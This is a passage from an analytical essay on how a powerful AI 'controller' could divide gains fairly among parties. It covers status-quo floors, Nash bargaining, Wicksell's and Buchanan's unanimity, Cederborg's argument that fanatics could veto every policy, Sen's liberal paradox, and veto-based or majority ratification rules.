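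Dalrymple's design already requires the controller to respect the "natural boundaries of humans". In 2022 he credited Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant with recent progress towards defining boundaries formally. According to a critic in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Critch has also suggested that respect for boundaries could be the fallback if negotiations fail. This is attractive because nobody can improve their position by threatening others if the fallback is that everyone leaves everyone else alone. But how egalitarian the fallback is depends largely on how property is defined. If the boundaries enclose only people's bodies, they rule out assault but don't settle who owns a river. If they also enclose property, they reproduce present holdings, minus whatever people gain from pollution and other intrusions.

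Starting from a fair initial position would directly address the charge of entrenchment, but the parties would first have to agree on what is fair. Equal shares are only one possibility. Someone who thinks, like the philosopher Robert Nozick, that people are entitled to whatever they got through just acquisition and voluntary exchange might say that the distribution of 4 and 1 was already fair.

All six results in the table give the first party at least 4 units and the second at least 1, so a floor at present holdings would allow any of them. The inequality in this example comes from a separate decision to use the status quo as the disagreement point. The founders could keep the floor and measure gains from a different point. They could also keep the disagreement point at 4 and 1 and give the second party four times the bargaining weight. The surplus of 5 units would then be split into 1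 and 4, leaving each party with 5. Equal holdings are possible here because the surplus is larger than the gap of 3 units between the parties.

### A rich party and a poor one

The surplus will often be smaller than the gap. Suppose one party has wealth of 100 and another has 10,000, and a controller produces another 1,000 for them to divide. Suppose also that each party's utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, so that doubling a party's wealth is worth the same to it whether it is rich or poor. If the poorer party receives x, the Nash product is

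ln((100 + x) / 100) × ln((11,000 − x) / 10,000)

| Poorer party receives | Richer party receives | Poorer party's gain | Richer party's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.693 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| 348 | 652 | 1.500 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.792 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| 900 | 100 | 2.303 | 0.010 | 0.023 |

The solver gives the richer party almost two thirds of the new wealth, although the poorer party needs it far more. This happens because the solver responds to the percentage by which one more unit would raise each party's gain. The poorer party's first 100 units double its wealth, and each later unit adds less utility. The richer party's returns diminish much more slowly, so its gain keeps growing almost in proportion to what it receives. A rule that maximized the sum of the two logarithms would give all 1,000 units to the poorer party, but it would require a common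 unit of utility, which the Nash solution does not.

The parties end with 448 and 10,652. The richer party used to have 100 times as much as the poorer and now has about 24 times as much, but the gap between them has grown from 9,900 to about 10,204. The bargain therefore reduced inequality as measured by the ratio but increased it as measured by the difference.

The floor is responsible for only part of this inequality. Equal shares would give each party half the total, which is 10,100 plus the gain. The richer party keeps its 10,000 only if that half is at least 10,000, so the gain has to be at least 9,900. In general, a floor at present holdings rules out equality whenever the gain is smaller than the original gap. With a gain of 1,000, the most equal outcome the floor allows is 1,100 and 10,000, a ratio of about 9. The Nash rule is responsible for the rest of the ratio of 24.

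Larger gains make equality possible, but the solver still doesn't choose it:

| Gain to divide | Poorer party ends with | Richer party ends with | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 448 | 10,652 | 24 | 10,204 |
| 9,900 | 2,800 | 17,200 | 6.1 | 14,400 |
| 100,000 | 29,545 | 80,555 | 2.7 | 51,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 343,700 | 666,400 | 1.9 | 322,700 |

If the floor protected only each party's previous standard of living, and the richer party needed 500 units to maintain its own, the parties could have 5,550 units each even with the smallest gain. But the richer party would lose 4,450 units, so it would presumably refuse to take part.

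### Unanimity and prior justice

Economists faced this problem over a century ago when they asked what makes a tax just. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if the vote was unanimous or nearly so. This rule is in effect a status-quo floor for the public budget. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, traces the idea to Swedish farmers' historical power to veto new taxes. Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of sharing the cost that leaves everyone better off. If nobody can find one, the project isn't worth doing.

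Wicksell didn't think the rule was enough. He wrote that a tax can be just only if property and incomes are justly distributed to begin with, as Shibata (2005) recounts in *Separating and Combining Fiscal Functions*. According to Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, he also rejected the claim that free competition produces just results, because the results depend on what people start with. To make the starting points fairer, he favoured land reform and confiscatory taxes on inheritance.

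But a parliament that followed Wicksell's rule could never pass those taxes, because the heirs would vote against them. Filoso (2026) argues in *The Impossible Unanimity* that Wicksell left this problem unsolved and that his two main successors each gave something up to avoid it. Richard Musgrave exempted redistribution from the unanimity requirement. He wanted one branch of government to correct the distribution through coercive taxes, after which another could fund public services by consent. James Buchanan (the economist, not the philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose definition of legitimacy appeared earlier) kept consent but dropped the demand for prior justice. He required unanimity on the choice of a constitution instead, where people who can't foresee their own future position might agree on fair rules.

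Both escapes are harder for a worldwide controller. Musgrave's would work within a country, because a floor on what the controller does need not stop parliament from taxing wealth, but nobody has the power to levy that tax between countries. James Buchanan's requires people to be uncertain about who will gain, and the owners of the leading AI companies already have a fairly good idea of who will gain from advanced AI.

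A veto can also remain after the reason for it no longer holds. Filoso counts 16 American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes, such as two thirds in California and three quarters in Arkansas, without requiring that the distribution be just first. The founders of a controller might likewise adopt a floor expecting someone else to deal with inequality, and the floor would remain even if no one did.

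Still, unanimity leaves room for redistribution. Shibata shows that people might unanimously agree to a transfer of income if it comes in the same package as something that benefits the person paying for it. Musgrave had thought they never would, since one person's gain is another's loss. In the wealth example, suppose the whole gain of 1,000 would go to the richer party by default. A package that includes the controller and a payment of 900 to the poorer party leaves the richer one 100 better off, so it has no reason to object. The two have to be agreed together, because the richer party would reject the payment alone and would have no reason to pay once it had the controller.

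### The twenty-seventh fur coat

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, attacked the ideal of government by unanimous consent. Under a unanimity rule, he wrote, I may keep my twenty-seventh fur coat rather than help feed your sick child. Rae argued that a government that does nothing has also chosen a policy, so the rule is wrong to treat inaction as neutral.

Brian Barry imagined five railway passengers in a compartment with no sign to say whether they may smoke. If changing the default requires everyone's agreement, one smoker can overrule four objectors when smoking is allowed by default, and one objector can overrule four smokers when it is forbidden. Unanimity therefore favours whoever likes the default, and the passengers can't use it to choose the default fairly.

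Rae's objection is weaker when there is a large surplus. If a controller produces enough to feed the child, the parties can feed her without taking the coat, which is all the floor forbids. But she gets fed only if someone bargains for her or the division rule favours her. If the controller's sole task is to prevent a catastrophe, it may produce no food, and feeding her would again require taking the coat. Rae acknowledged that other voting rules have similar faults. Majorities also pass up improvements and don't reliably vote for equality.

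### Starting from here

James Buchanan gave the best known defence of starting from the status quo in "Continuing Contract and the Status Quo", a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*. "We start from here," he wrote. He denied that this amounted to approval, since almost anyone would prefer some other arrangement. He argued that existing rights are special only because they exist, and that anyone who wants to impose different ones has to explain who is entitled to impose them and where that entitlement comes from.

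Critics of a status-quo floor face a serious question about who has the authority to redistribute before the bargain. Suppose the founders decide that the richer party's holding of 10,000 units is unjust and program the controller to take half. They would be claiming authority over that party before the bargain that is supposed to give the controller its authority. A democrat can answer that an elected parliament has the right to tax. James Buchanan thought that even a majority violates the social contract if it changes people's basic rights without their consent, but many people would see that as a good reason to doubt his version of the contract.

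He didn't expect the status quo to last for ever. In his example, two people, A and B, would have 10 units and 2 units in a state of anarchy, where each has to defend what he has. They agree to disarm, save 5 units each, and end up with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that anarchy would now give them 6 each. B could do well by breaking the agreement, so A may willingly accept a new division, such as 13 and 9. (Nash bargaining from 10 and 2 gives 15 and 7, as in the original agreement. From 6 and 6 it would give 11 each, so A has conceded about half of what the new balance of power would justify.)

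A gives way here because B has become more dangerous, and would have had no reason to offer anything if B had become weaker. A writer on Econlib points out that James Buchanan's parties are equal only in being free to say yes or no, and that people who are better at predation than at production may have to be bought off before they agree to stop. Another Econlib post calls this kind of theory a just-so story meant to rationalise the status quo, and reports that Buchanan freely agreed.

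A controller could also remove the pressure on A to make concessions. In James Buchanan's account, people obey the rules less willingly as the rules drift further from what they could expect to get by renegotiating. Enforcement then becomes more expensive, which gives the people who benefit from the old rules a reason to concede something. He noted that a sufficiently determined government could maintain almost any set of rights. A controller that nobody could evade might do so at little expense for as long as its term lasted. Its floor could then entrench a distribution much more firmly than the same floor in an ordinary constitution, where fear of unrest encourages the rich to compromise.

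### Threats and unjust starting points

John Rawls thought a theory of bargaining could not yield a theory of justice without a morally acceptable starting point. He was responding to Richard Braithwaite, who in 1955 described two neighbours with thin walls and the same single free hour each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet. Both hate it when they play at the same time, but Luke hates it more. Braithwaite calculated that Matthew should have 27 evenings to Luke's 16, because Matthew has less to lose if they fail to agree. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Barry later built much of a book on the same case, distinguishing justice as impartiality from justice as mutual advantage, in which bargaining power can affect the terms.

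In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Christiano finds the same pattern in ordinary economic life. He argues that people should have power over an agreement in proportion to their stake in it, but that free bargaining tends to give more power to those with less at stake. A worker who will go hungry without a job has more at stake than the employer but less power, because the employer can more easily walk away. Similarly, the average Bangladeshi has more at stake in climate negotiations than the average American. One remedy he proposes is to redistribute resources before bargaining begins, so that failure would be less disastrous for the weaker side. In the 10-unit example, raising the second party's fallback from 1 unit to 3 raises its share from 3.5 to 4.5.

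David Gauthier accepted that bargaining power should count but tried to exclude the part that comes from harming people. Under his proviso, adapted from Locke, nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. In the earlier example, a party that expected 6 units from its own machine, and could use it to destroy the other party's only unit, ended up with 8 units to the other's 2. The proviso restores the lost unit, which changes the result to 7.5 and 2.5. The first party keeps the advantage of having built the machine, which a follower of Barry would still want it to justify.

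Gauthier illustrated the need for the proviso with a society of masters and slaves. One master observes that whips and overseers are expensive, and suggests freeing the slaves if they agree to go on serving. The deal is a Pareto improvement, since both sides would be better off than under slavery. The masters free the slaves, who soon stop serving because only coercion had made the deal worth accepting, and the coercion is gone. A controller that enforced the deal would have kept them serving.

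Governments have made settlements of this kind. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, parliament set aside £20m to compensate the slave owners. It gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The compensation probably made abolition easier to pass, but it is also a clear case of a floor protecting something that nobody had a right to.

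Dalrymple's baseline excludes threats that depend on having a superintelligence, but a world without one still contains armies, nuclear weapons and debts that corrupt governments ran up in their citizens' names. A boundary baseline or Gauthier's proviso would exclude more of these, if the parties could agree which counted as harm.

Excluding threats may also make an agreement less stable. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compares two disagreement points in a model of cooperation between agents who live too far apart to communicate. In the first, each agent pursues its own goals. In the second, which Nash proposed in 1953, each chooses the fallback that most improves its bargaining position. The second can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had bargained. But under the first, two agents who cooperate can harm a third as a side effect, and sometimes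 the two would do better to leave than to accept any agreement that compensates the third. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against the first disagreement point. But the argument is only about stability, and the two governments on the river would also have done better without the fishing families.

### What the floor is good for

The floor matters most to the poor, although most criticism of it concerns the rich. With logarithmic utility, losing 50 units lowers the utility of a party that has 100 by about 0.69, but that of a party that has 10,000 by only 0.005. A controller that maximised total wealth could move a village to make room for a reservoir that benefits everyone else, and the village would have no way to refuse. With a floor, the village can refuse until somebody offers it something as good as what it would lose.

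But the people who benefit from a veto are not always weak. Rae's history of consent includes John C. Calhoun, the American politician who wanted each major interest to be able to block the federal government. He was defending the slaveholding South, which was a minority in Congress but held millions of people in bondage.

Founders who want to protect the poor without fully protecting large fortunes could vary the floor with wealth. They might guarantee everything a party has up to some decent standard, and only 95% of anything above it. If the standard were 1,000, the richer party in the example would be guaranteed 1,000 plus 95% of 9,000, or 9,550. The remaining 450, added to the gain of 1,000, could raise the poorer party from 100 to as much as 1,550. The richer party would lose at most 4.5%, which it might accept to avoid a dangerous race to build AI, though it would have no obligation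 to.

The other main argument for a full guarantee is that it encourages participation. A controller that limits computing hardware needs the cooperation of the companies and states that own most of it, and they are unlikely to join a project that might take their wealth. If the alternative is a real chance of catastrophe for everybody, even an egalitarian could accept unequal terms to avoid it. But this argument justifies only the concessions needed to get those owners to join. It doesn't show that they deserve to keep everything, and it doesn't apply to rich people whose cooperation nobody needs.

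Existing holdings also have the practical advantage of being easy to identify. Ammann mentions that powerful AI systems might respect existing property rights because many agents can conveniently coordinate on them. James Buchanan valued the status quo for a similar reason, since people can plan only if they can predict what others will do. Both arguments would apply equally to any other distribution that was as well known and settled.

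Finally, the floor may be temporary, because the controller's timer will run out. This does little to prevent entrenchment if the floor rises at each renewal to whatever the parties then have. In the river example, such a floor kept the fishing families out. But if the floor stays where it was at the launch, it matters less as wealth grows. In the example with a gain of 1,000,000, the original floors protect only 10,100 of the 1,010,100 units that exist at the end of the first term, about 1%. The parties could divide the rest again.

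### Alice, Bob and rapid growth

Ammann accepts that the rich typically get richer from trade, with gains in proportion to what each party starts with. She suggests this may be tolerable if everyone's wealth is growing reliably and very fast. Suppose Alice has 2 units of resources, Bob has 1, and both double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches her current level a year later.

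Bob's delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio of Alice's wealth to his, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If wealth doubles every year, even someone who starts with a hundredth of Alice's wealth is less than seven years behind her. The argument depends heavily on that growth rate. At roughly 3% a year, the rate at which the world economy has been growing, Bob would be 23 years behind Alice, and the person with a hundredth of her wealth would be 156 years behind.

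Logarithmic utility makes Ammann's case look even stronger. Alice is always 0.69 ahead of Bob in utility, while each year of doubling adds 0.69 to both. After ten years, the gap between them is only a tenth of what each has gained. Bob would have good reason to choose this growth over a world in which both stayed poor but equal.

But the parties could also have the growth and share it more equally. A year's delay matters a great deal to someone who needs medicine this year. And doubling can't go on forever. When it stops, Bob no longer catches up to where Alice was a year earlier, and he has half as much as she does from then on.

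Some goods don't become more plentiful as people get richer. If there is one house on the lake, Alice can outbid Bob for it this year with 2 units against his 1. Next year he will have 2, but she will have 4 and can outbid him again. Economists call such goods positional, because getting them depends on how much a person has relative to others. People may also judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their neighbours. Under a floor defined by resources, Bob would count as better off every year, even if his share of everything scarce stayed the same or fell.

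Political power is partly positional too. Alice can always spend twice as much as Bob on lobbying, lawyers or a better AI advocate, and use them to influence the next round of bargaining. Suppose she obtains rules under which her wealth keeps doubling every year while his grows by 50%. After ten years she has 2,048 units and he has about 58. He is more than five years behind her instead of one, and the delay keeps growing. A floor at Bob's original holdings would not have prevented this, because he gained every year.

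Ammann does make her suggestion conditional on everyone's growth being robust, the condition most in doubt for people who live by their work. A commenter on her essay complained that she had not accounted for the "intelligence curse", the worry that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI can do their jobs. If Bob's income comes from his labour and Alice's from data centres, there is no reason to expect their incomes to grow at the same rate. Shibata, writing about taxes, argues that the injustice lies in who owns the means of production, not in the resulting incomes, and that equal ownership would remove the need to redistribute income. Giving Bob a stake in the data centres would tie his growth to Alice's. A floor at present holdings would allow this for any new data centres that the controller made possible, but Alice would keep those she already had.

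## Preferences about other people, vetoes and majority ratification

A floor can guarantee that Bob never has fewer resources than he started with, but he may care about more than resources. If he thinks some of his neighbours deserve to suffer, he may consider a policy that makes everyone richer worse than no policy at all. If the solver counts his opinion of his neighbours when it calculates whether he is worse off, he can prevent any agreement. Without an agreement, the sixth premise of the argument for legitimacy fails, because it requires the parties to reach one and ratify it properly.

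### How fanatics gain leverage from a lottery

The commenter who warned Dalrymple about fanatics was Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a very powerful AI. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he had already found the same fault in a parliamentary form of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In that proposal, each living person has a delegate who knows what that person would want after ideal reflection, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must act as if the vote will be settled by a lottery in which an option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning, although no lottery takes place. This stops a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else.

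Suppose a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt these heretics as much as possible. The fanatics' delegates will vote for this unless the heretics' delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates give in, because they consider even a small chance of the worst punishment worse than the lesser one. The lesser punishment can be appalling, as long as the AI could inflict something far worse.

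Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. In his example, 1% of the population would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, choosing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. They would do slightly better by accepting nothing and letting the fanatics have everything, so the fanatics can "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the baseline for negotiations. He added that anyone who might miss this problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal.

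The size of the threat depends on how bad hell is compared with how good heaven is. If they were equally intense, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and the fanatics could extract only about a fiftieth of what the others hoped for. If hell were 1,000 times as intense, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and the others would accept a good deal of suffering to avoid it. A Nash solver would measure the others' gains from that figure, but would leave them above it, because it selects an outcome from which both sides gain.

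### Gregg, Jeff and the empty menu

In April 2024 Cederborg made the same objection to Dalrymple's plan. Dalrymple answered that his dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. This restriction removes the fanatics' threat, and Cederborg agreed that the difference was important. But the rule also protects fanatics, some of whom would consider an AI that let heretics escape punishment worse than no AI.

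He imagined two such people, Gregg and Jeff, who define "heretic" so differently that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Any policy that improves anyone's life is then a loss to Gregg or to Jeff. The argument has four premises:

1. Gregg and Jeff each count any benefit to a heretic as a loss to themselves.
2. Everyone is a heretic to at least one of them.
3. Nothing the controller can offer would make up for the loss.
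4. Both are parties, and the floor takes their preferences as they are.

Therefore no policy that benefits anyone clears the floor.

In later discussions, Cederborg gave versions that assume less. One fanatic and one heretic are enough, if the fanatic rejects any controller that doesn't punish the heretic and the heretic rejects any that does. The parties don't have to be hostile. In one of his examples, builders in ancient Egypt used the stones of a ruined temple for a newer one, which later fell down too. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Hardly anyone else would mind either way, but the stones can't go into both. If each man would rather have no controller than one that neglects the duty he believes in, no controller is acceptable to both.

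Arbital suggests that an AI should stay out of matters on which people's considered wishes conflict, such as pizza toppings. That advice doesn't suit the temples, because Intef and Ahmose both regard leaving the stones on the ground as a serious wrong.

An empty menu would not give Gregg what he wants either. The floor compares each policy with a world without superintelligence, but if the talks fail, the parties return to a world in which companies and governments are racing to build it. Someone else may then build an AI that spares the heretics. Gregg might relent if he thought about this, but he doesn't have to, because his veto depends only on the comparison with the world without superintelligence.

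### Are such preferences real?

Some evidence suggests that many people want others to suffer forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, 1,084 of whom met the inclusion criteria. The researchers asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only people who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length for such punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These people made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

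The researchers advise caution. The questions were abstract, the online samples were not representative, and many respondents contradicted themselves. Most believers in hell also think that only God may create one. Above all, agreeing with a survey statement is very different from turning down clean water and protection from pandemics because heretics would benefit too.

But two people are enough for the emptiness argument. If 1% of humanity holds such a view, and only one in a million of those would stick to it whatever the consequences, that still leaves 83 people. We can't safely assume that they all agree about who the heretics are.

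Some of Cederborg's critics hope that fanatics would change their minds if they knew more and thought longer. That may be true of many, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a fanatic who became more like the person he wished to be might become more devout, not more tolerant. Dalrymple's plan couldn't rely on such a change anyway, because it uses the wishes people express through the elicitors.

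### Can the others buy the fanatics off?

A commenter who debated this with Cederborg gave an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a controller can make 20 more. The heretics care only about their own cake. The fanatic gains one unit of utility for each extra cake he gets and loses one for each extra cake a heretic gets. If each heretic gets one more cake and the fanatic gets 11, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units, so everyone is better off.

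This is also the division that Nash bargaining from the status quo would select. Suppose the fanatic loses k units for every cake that a heretic gains. If each heretic gets x cakes, the product of the ten gains is

x⁹ × (20 − 9x − 9kx)

which is largest when x = 2 / (k + 1).

| Fanatic's loss per heretic's cake (k) | Extra cakes for each heretic | Extra cakes for the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
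| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 18.2 |

The fanatic gains 2 units of utility in every row, and the rest of his cake compensates him for other people's good fortune. Dalrymple's restricted dictator produces the same divisions. When k is 1, a heretic who won the draw could take 10 cakes but would have to give the other 10 to the fanatic to keep the fanatic's utility at the floor, and a one-in-ten chance of 10 cakes is worth one cake.

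A single fanatic with a limited dislike of heretics therefore still leaves options on the menu, but his dislike reduces everyone else's share. Someone who doesn't mind heretics could also claim that his k was 9 and raise his share from 2 cakes to 18.2. The solver can't verify the claim, and extreme preferences are easy to fake when the penalty for being caught is small.

Two fanatics who dislike each other are harder to satisfy. Suppose each minds the other getting a cake k times as much as he enjoys getting one himself. If Gregg gets a cakes and Jeff gets b, both come out ahead only if a is more than k × b and b is more than k × a, which is impossible once k is 1 or more. The third premise, that no compensation would be enough for them, is therefore stronger than necessary. The argument works if each minds the other's gain as much as he enjoys his own.

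The commenter observed that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. A man who buys bread from a baker of another faith evidently wants the bread more than he resents the baker's profit, so for most people k is probably well below 1. But people consider some things too sacred to trade, and research on these "sacred values" has found that offers to bargain over them can backfire. For example, the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest places, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest place in Judaism. Most people with a claim to the site tolerate governments that leave it as it is, and they might tolerate a controller that did the same.

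Cederborg answered that some people care deeply about who determines the fate of the world. To them, an AI that fails in its duty to punish is unethical, and no good it does later changes that, just as a murderer who gives to charity is still a murderer. The commenter suggested measuring gains relative to a world in which the controller exists but does nothing, so that nobody could object to its existence. Cederborg replied that someone might not think a machine that does nothing is in charge, and would object as soon as it acted.

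The first three premises are probably true of somebody, although nobody has shown this. The designers can't do much about such a person's convictions, but they can change the fourth premise, which concerns who has a veto and which preferences count.

### Eight billion vetoes

Vetoes become a problem even without a pair like Gregg and Jeff. If each of n people independently has probability p of rejecting every policy, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the table, p is one in a million.

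| People with a veto | Chance that nobody rejects everything |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |
| 8 billion | About 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴ |

For an even chance that none of eight billion people rejects everything, each person's probability of doing so would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. Objections are not independent, since members of a sect or a party tend to object together, which raises the chance a little. If people always decided in groups of 1,000, there would be eight million groups, and the chance would rise to about 0.03%. Even that figure is too optimistic, because the menu can be empty even when nobody rejects everything. Intef and Ahmose would each accept a controller that rebuilt the right temple, but they disagree about which temple that is.

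### Sen's prude

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that preferences about other people's lives cause problems even with only two people. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

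If each man decides about his own reading, Prude won't read the book and Lewd will. Yet both would rather Prude read it and Lewd didn't. Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both give at least two people a small private sphere and respect every unanimous preference.

Dalrymple's design aims to protect people's boundaries and find Pareto-optimal policies. The floor makes the conflict between these aims depend on the status quo. If nobody is reading the book under the status quo, Prude can veto any policy that gives it to Lewd. If Lewd is already reading it, the solver can improve things for both by having the controller take the book from him and make Prude read it. Two consenting adults may be entitled to make that trade, but it would be an odd thing for a controller to enforce. Designers can avoid such results only by letting boundaries override some unanimous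 preferences or by disregarding some preferences altogether.

### Ignoring meddlesome preferences

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed the second of these in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences about what someone has or does herself from external preferences about what other people should get. If neighbours want a woman to have less because of her race, counting their wish treats her as worth less than they are. Harsanyi, who also described the joint-bargaining paradox, wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Goodin called excluding preferences "laundering" them, and pointed out that people partly do it themselves because they are reluctant to defend mean-spirited wishes in public.

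In the cake example, laundering sets k to 0, and everyone gets two cakes. But a fanatic whose k is really 1 gains 2 units and loses 18 by his own standards, which leaves him 16 units below the status quo. Dalrymple wanted a Pareto improvement both by the citizens' own standards and from an impartial view of their well-being. Laundering gives the fanatic an improvement from the impartial view at the expense of one by his own standards.

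The designers would also have to decide how much to launder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include the person's moral judgements. People asked for their preferences could report either kind or a mixture. Keeping only the welfare preferences would remove Gregg's hatred, but it would also remove a mother's concern for her son and a campaigner's concern for hens. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a small minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them from a majority who cared very little, which Arbital counts as an advantage. The fanatics gain their influence in much the same way, so a rule that ignores every preference about others would remove this influence from both groups.

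A narrower filter, like Harsanyi's, requires someone to say what counts as malice. A widow who wants her husband's murderer in prison may be seeking safety, justice or revenge, and probably couldn't say how much of each. The filter also wouldn't catch Intef and Ahmose, who wish nobody any harm.

The designers could avoid judging motives by defining the floor in terms of particular goods. For example, davidad's floor guarantees everyone enough resources for their previous standard of living, and another could guarantee that the controller will not injure anyone. Gregg keeps his house, his income and his health when the heretics prosper, so he has no veto. This is probably the most practical repair, but the designers must still judge which losses matter when they choose the goods to protect. They might protect Ahmose's income but not his temple, even though he might gladly give up some income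 to save it.

### Letting each person decide what counts about her

Cederborg's own fix is to give people influence over which preferences about them an AI counts. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he suggests that an AI should count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule protects everyone else. Gregg's wish to see Steve punished fails both tests. Cederborg considers such influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and accepts that there will be many borderline cases.

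Some of those cases are central to a controller's purpose. Suppose Steve is training a dangerous AI in his basement, and everybody else wants the controller to stop him. If this is a preference about Steve, he can refuse to let it count. The designers could classify it as a preference about the machine, but then Gregg could say that he only wants a world without heresy and has no interest in Steve. The test of concern for well-being is also hard to apply, since inquisitors have claimed to torture people for the good of their souls. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of the rule, which would presumably exclude the inquisitor, but someone would still have to decide which preferences that reading excludes.

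The rule also doesn't cover the temple stones, because they aren't part of anyone's person. A designer could give control over them to whoever has the best claim, but Intef and Ahmose disagree about who that is.

### Fewer parties or a lower threshold

Bargaining among a few large parties makes agreement more likely. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* uses a basic case of two parties, which might be states, companies or individuals. If five blocs each have a 1% chance of rejecting everything, the chance that none does is 95%. With 193 governments it falls to 14%, so even a bargain among states could easily fail.

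Moving the veto from individuals to governments lets whoever is in power decide whose preferences count. A government will usually ignore the few fanatics among its citizens, but it can also ignore the people those fanatics want to hurt, and sometimes fanatics control the government.

The alternative is to keep many parties but require less than unanimity. A rule that 99.9% of people must be no worse off would stop Gregg and Jeff from blocking everything. It would also allow a policy that ruined 8.3 million people, who might all belong to one minority.

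The proportional veto core lets each group block a share of the options equal to its share of the population, like one of the voting rules that Dong and colleagues studied. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, recommend veto-based rules when the main concern is to avoid outcomes that a minority finds untenable. They also found a fast way to compute which options remain unblocked.

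Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, adapted the veto idea to AI policies, of which there are infinitely many. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it would take each action in each situation. Together, the possible policies fill a many-sided shape. A group can block a policy if all its members prefer every policy in a large enough region of the shape. For a group with 60% of the people, a region with slightly more than 40% of the volume is enough. This small margin ensures that at least one policy is always left unblocked.

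The method uses only the order in which people rank policies, so a fanatic gains nothing by saying that he hates heretics nine times as much, but a person whom a policy would kill also has no more weight than one whom it would annoy. If heretics are 10% of the population, they can block every policy that persecutes them without help when those policies fill 8% of the shape's volume, but they need allies when the policies fill 30%. That volume depends on which situations and actions the modellers describe, so a technical decision about the model can determine whether a minority is safe. Voters can also misreport their rankings. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a pessimist, who judges a set of surviving options by the worst of them, can quickly work out how to do this to his advantage.

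### Ratification by weighted majority

The review in the 2022 design uses a much simpler threshold, a weighted majority vote, so the solver's policy can pass even if Gregg and Jeff vote against it.

Majority voting can leave any party worse off. Suppose five parties have one vote each, and a policy gives four of them 2 more units while the fifth falls from 6 units to 1. The policy passes by four votes to one. A guaranteed minimum above 1 unit would have ruled it out, so the founders cannot promise everyone such a minimum and also let a majority decide whether to keep it. davidad would let the parties replace majority voting with another procedure, such as a two-thirds rule, but only if a weighted majority prefers it, so the fifth party can't get a more protective procedure without votes from the other four.

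The founders could combine a floor with majority ratification by having the solver consider only policies that clear the floor, then letting the majority accept or reject its choice. No vote could then push anyone below the floor. But there might again be no policy that clears it, unless the floor covered only particular goods. The majority could also use its power to reject policies to bargain for a larger share. If three equal parties have 9 units to divide above their floors, the solver gives them 3 each. Two of them could vote down every proposal until the third agreed to new weights, and end up with almost 4.5 each. The third would gain almost nothing, but couldn't complain that its floor had been breached. To prevent this, the parties could fix the weights in advance and allow a rejection only for stated reasons, such as a mistake in the model.

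One of the best reasons to hold a vote is to find mistakes. The solver may calculate that a village will be no worse off after moving, because its new fields are as large as the old ones. The villagers can read the report and point out that the new fields flood every spring. A vote also lets people make the decision themselves, whereas the engineer deployed policy C without asking anyone. Those who vote for the policy, knowing what it involves, have given something close to consent. On a democratic view, the vote can bind the others too, if everyone had an equal say.

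Weighted votes make that last condition hard to meet. The 2022 design does not specify whether the weights follow population, money or the computers each party contributes. If they follow contributions, the review resembles a shareholders' meeting, and a majority of shareholders has no authority over people who never bought shares. Even with equal votes and a two-thirds requirement, about 2.8 billion people could be outvoted. A 90% requirement would reduce this to 830 million but give any tenth of humanity a veto.

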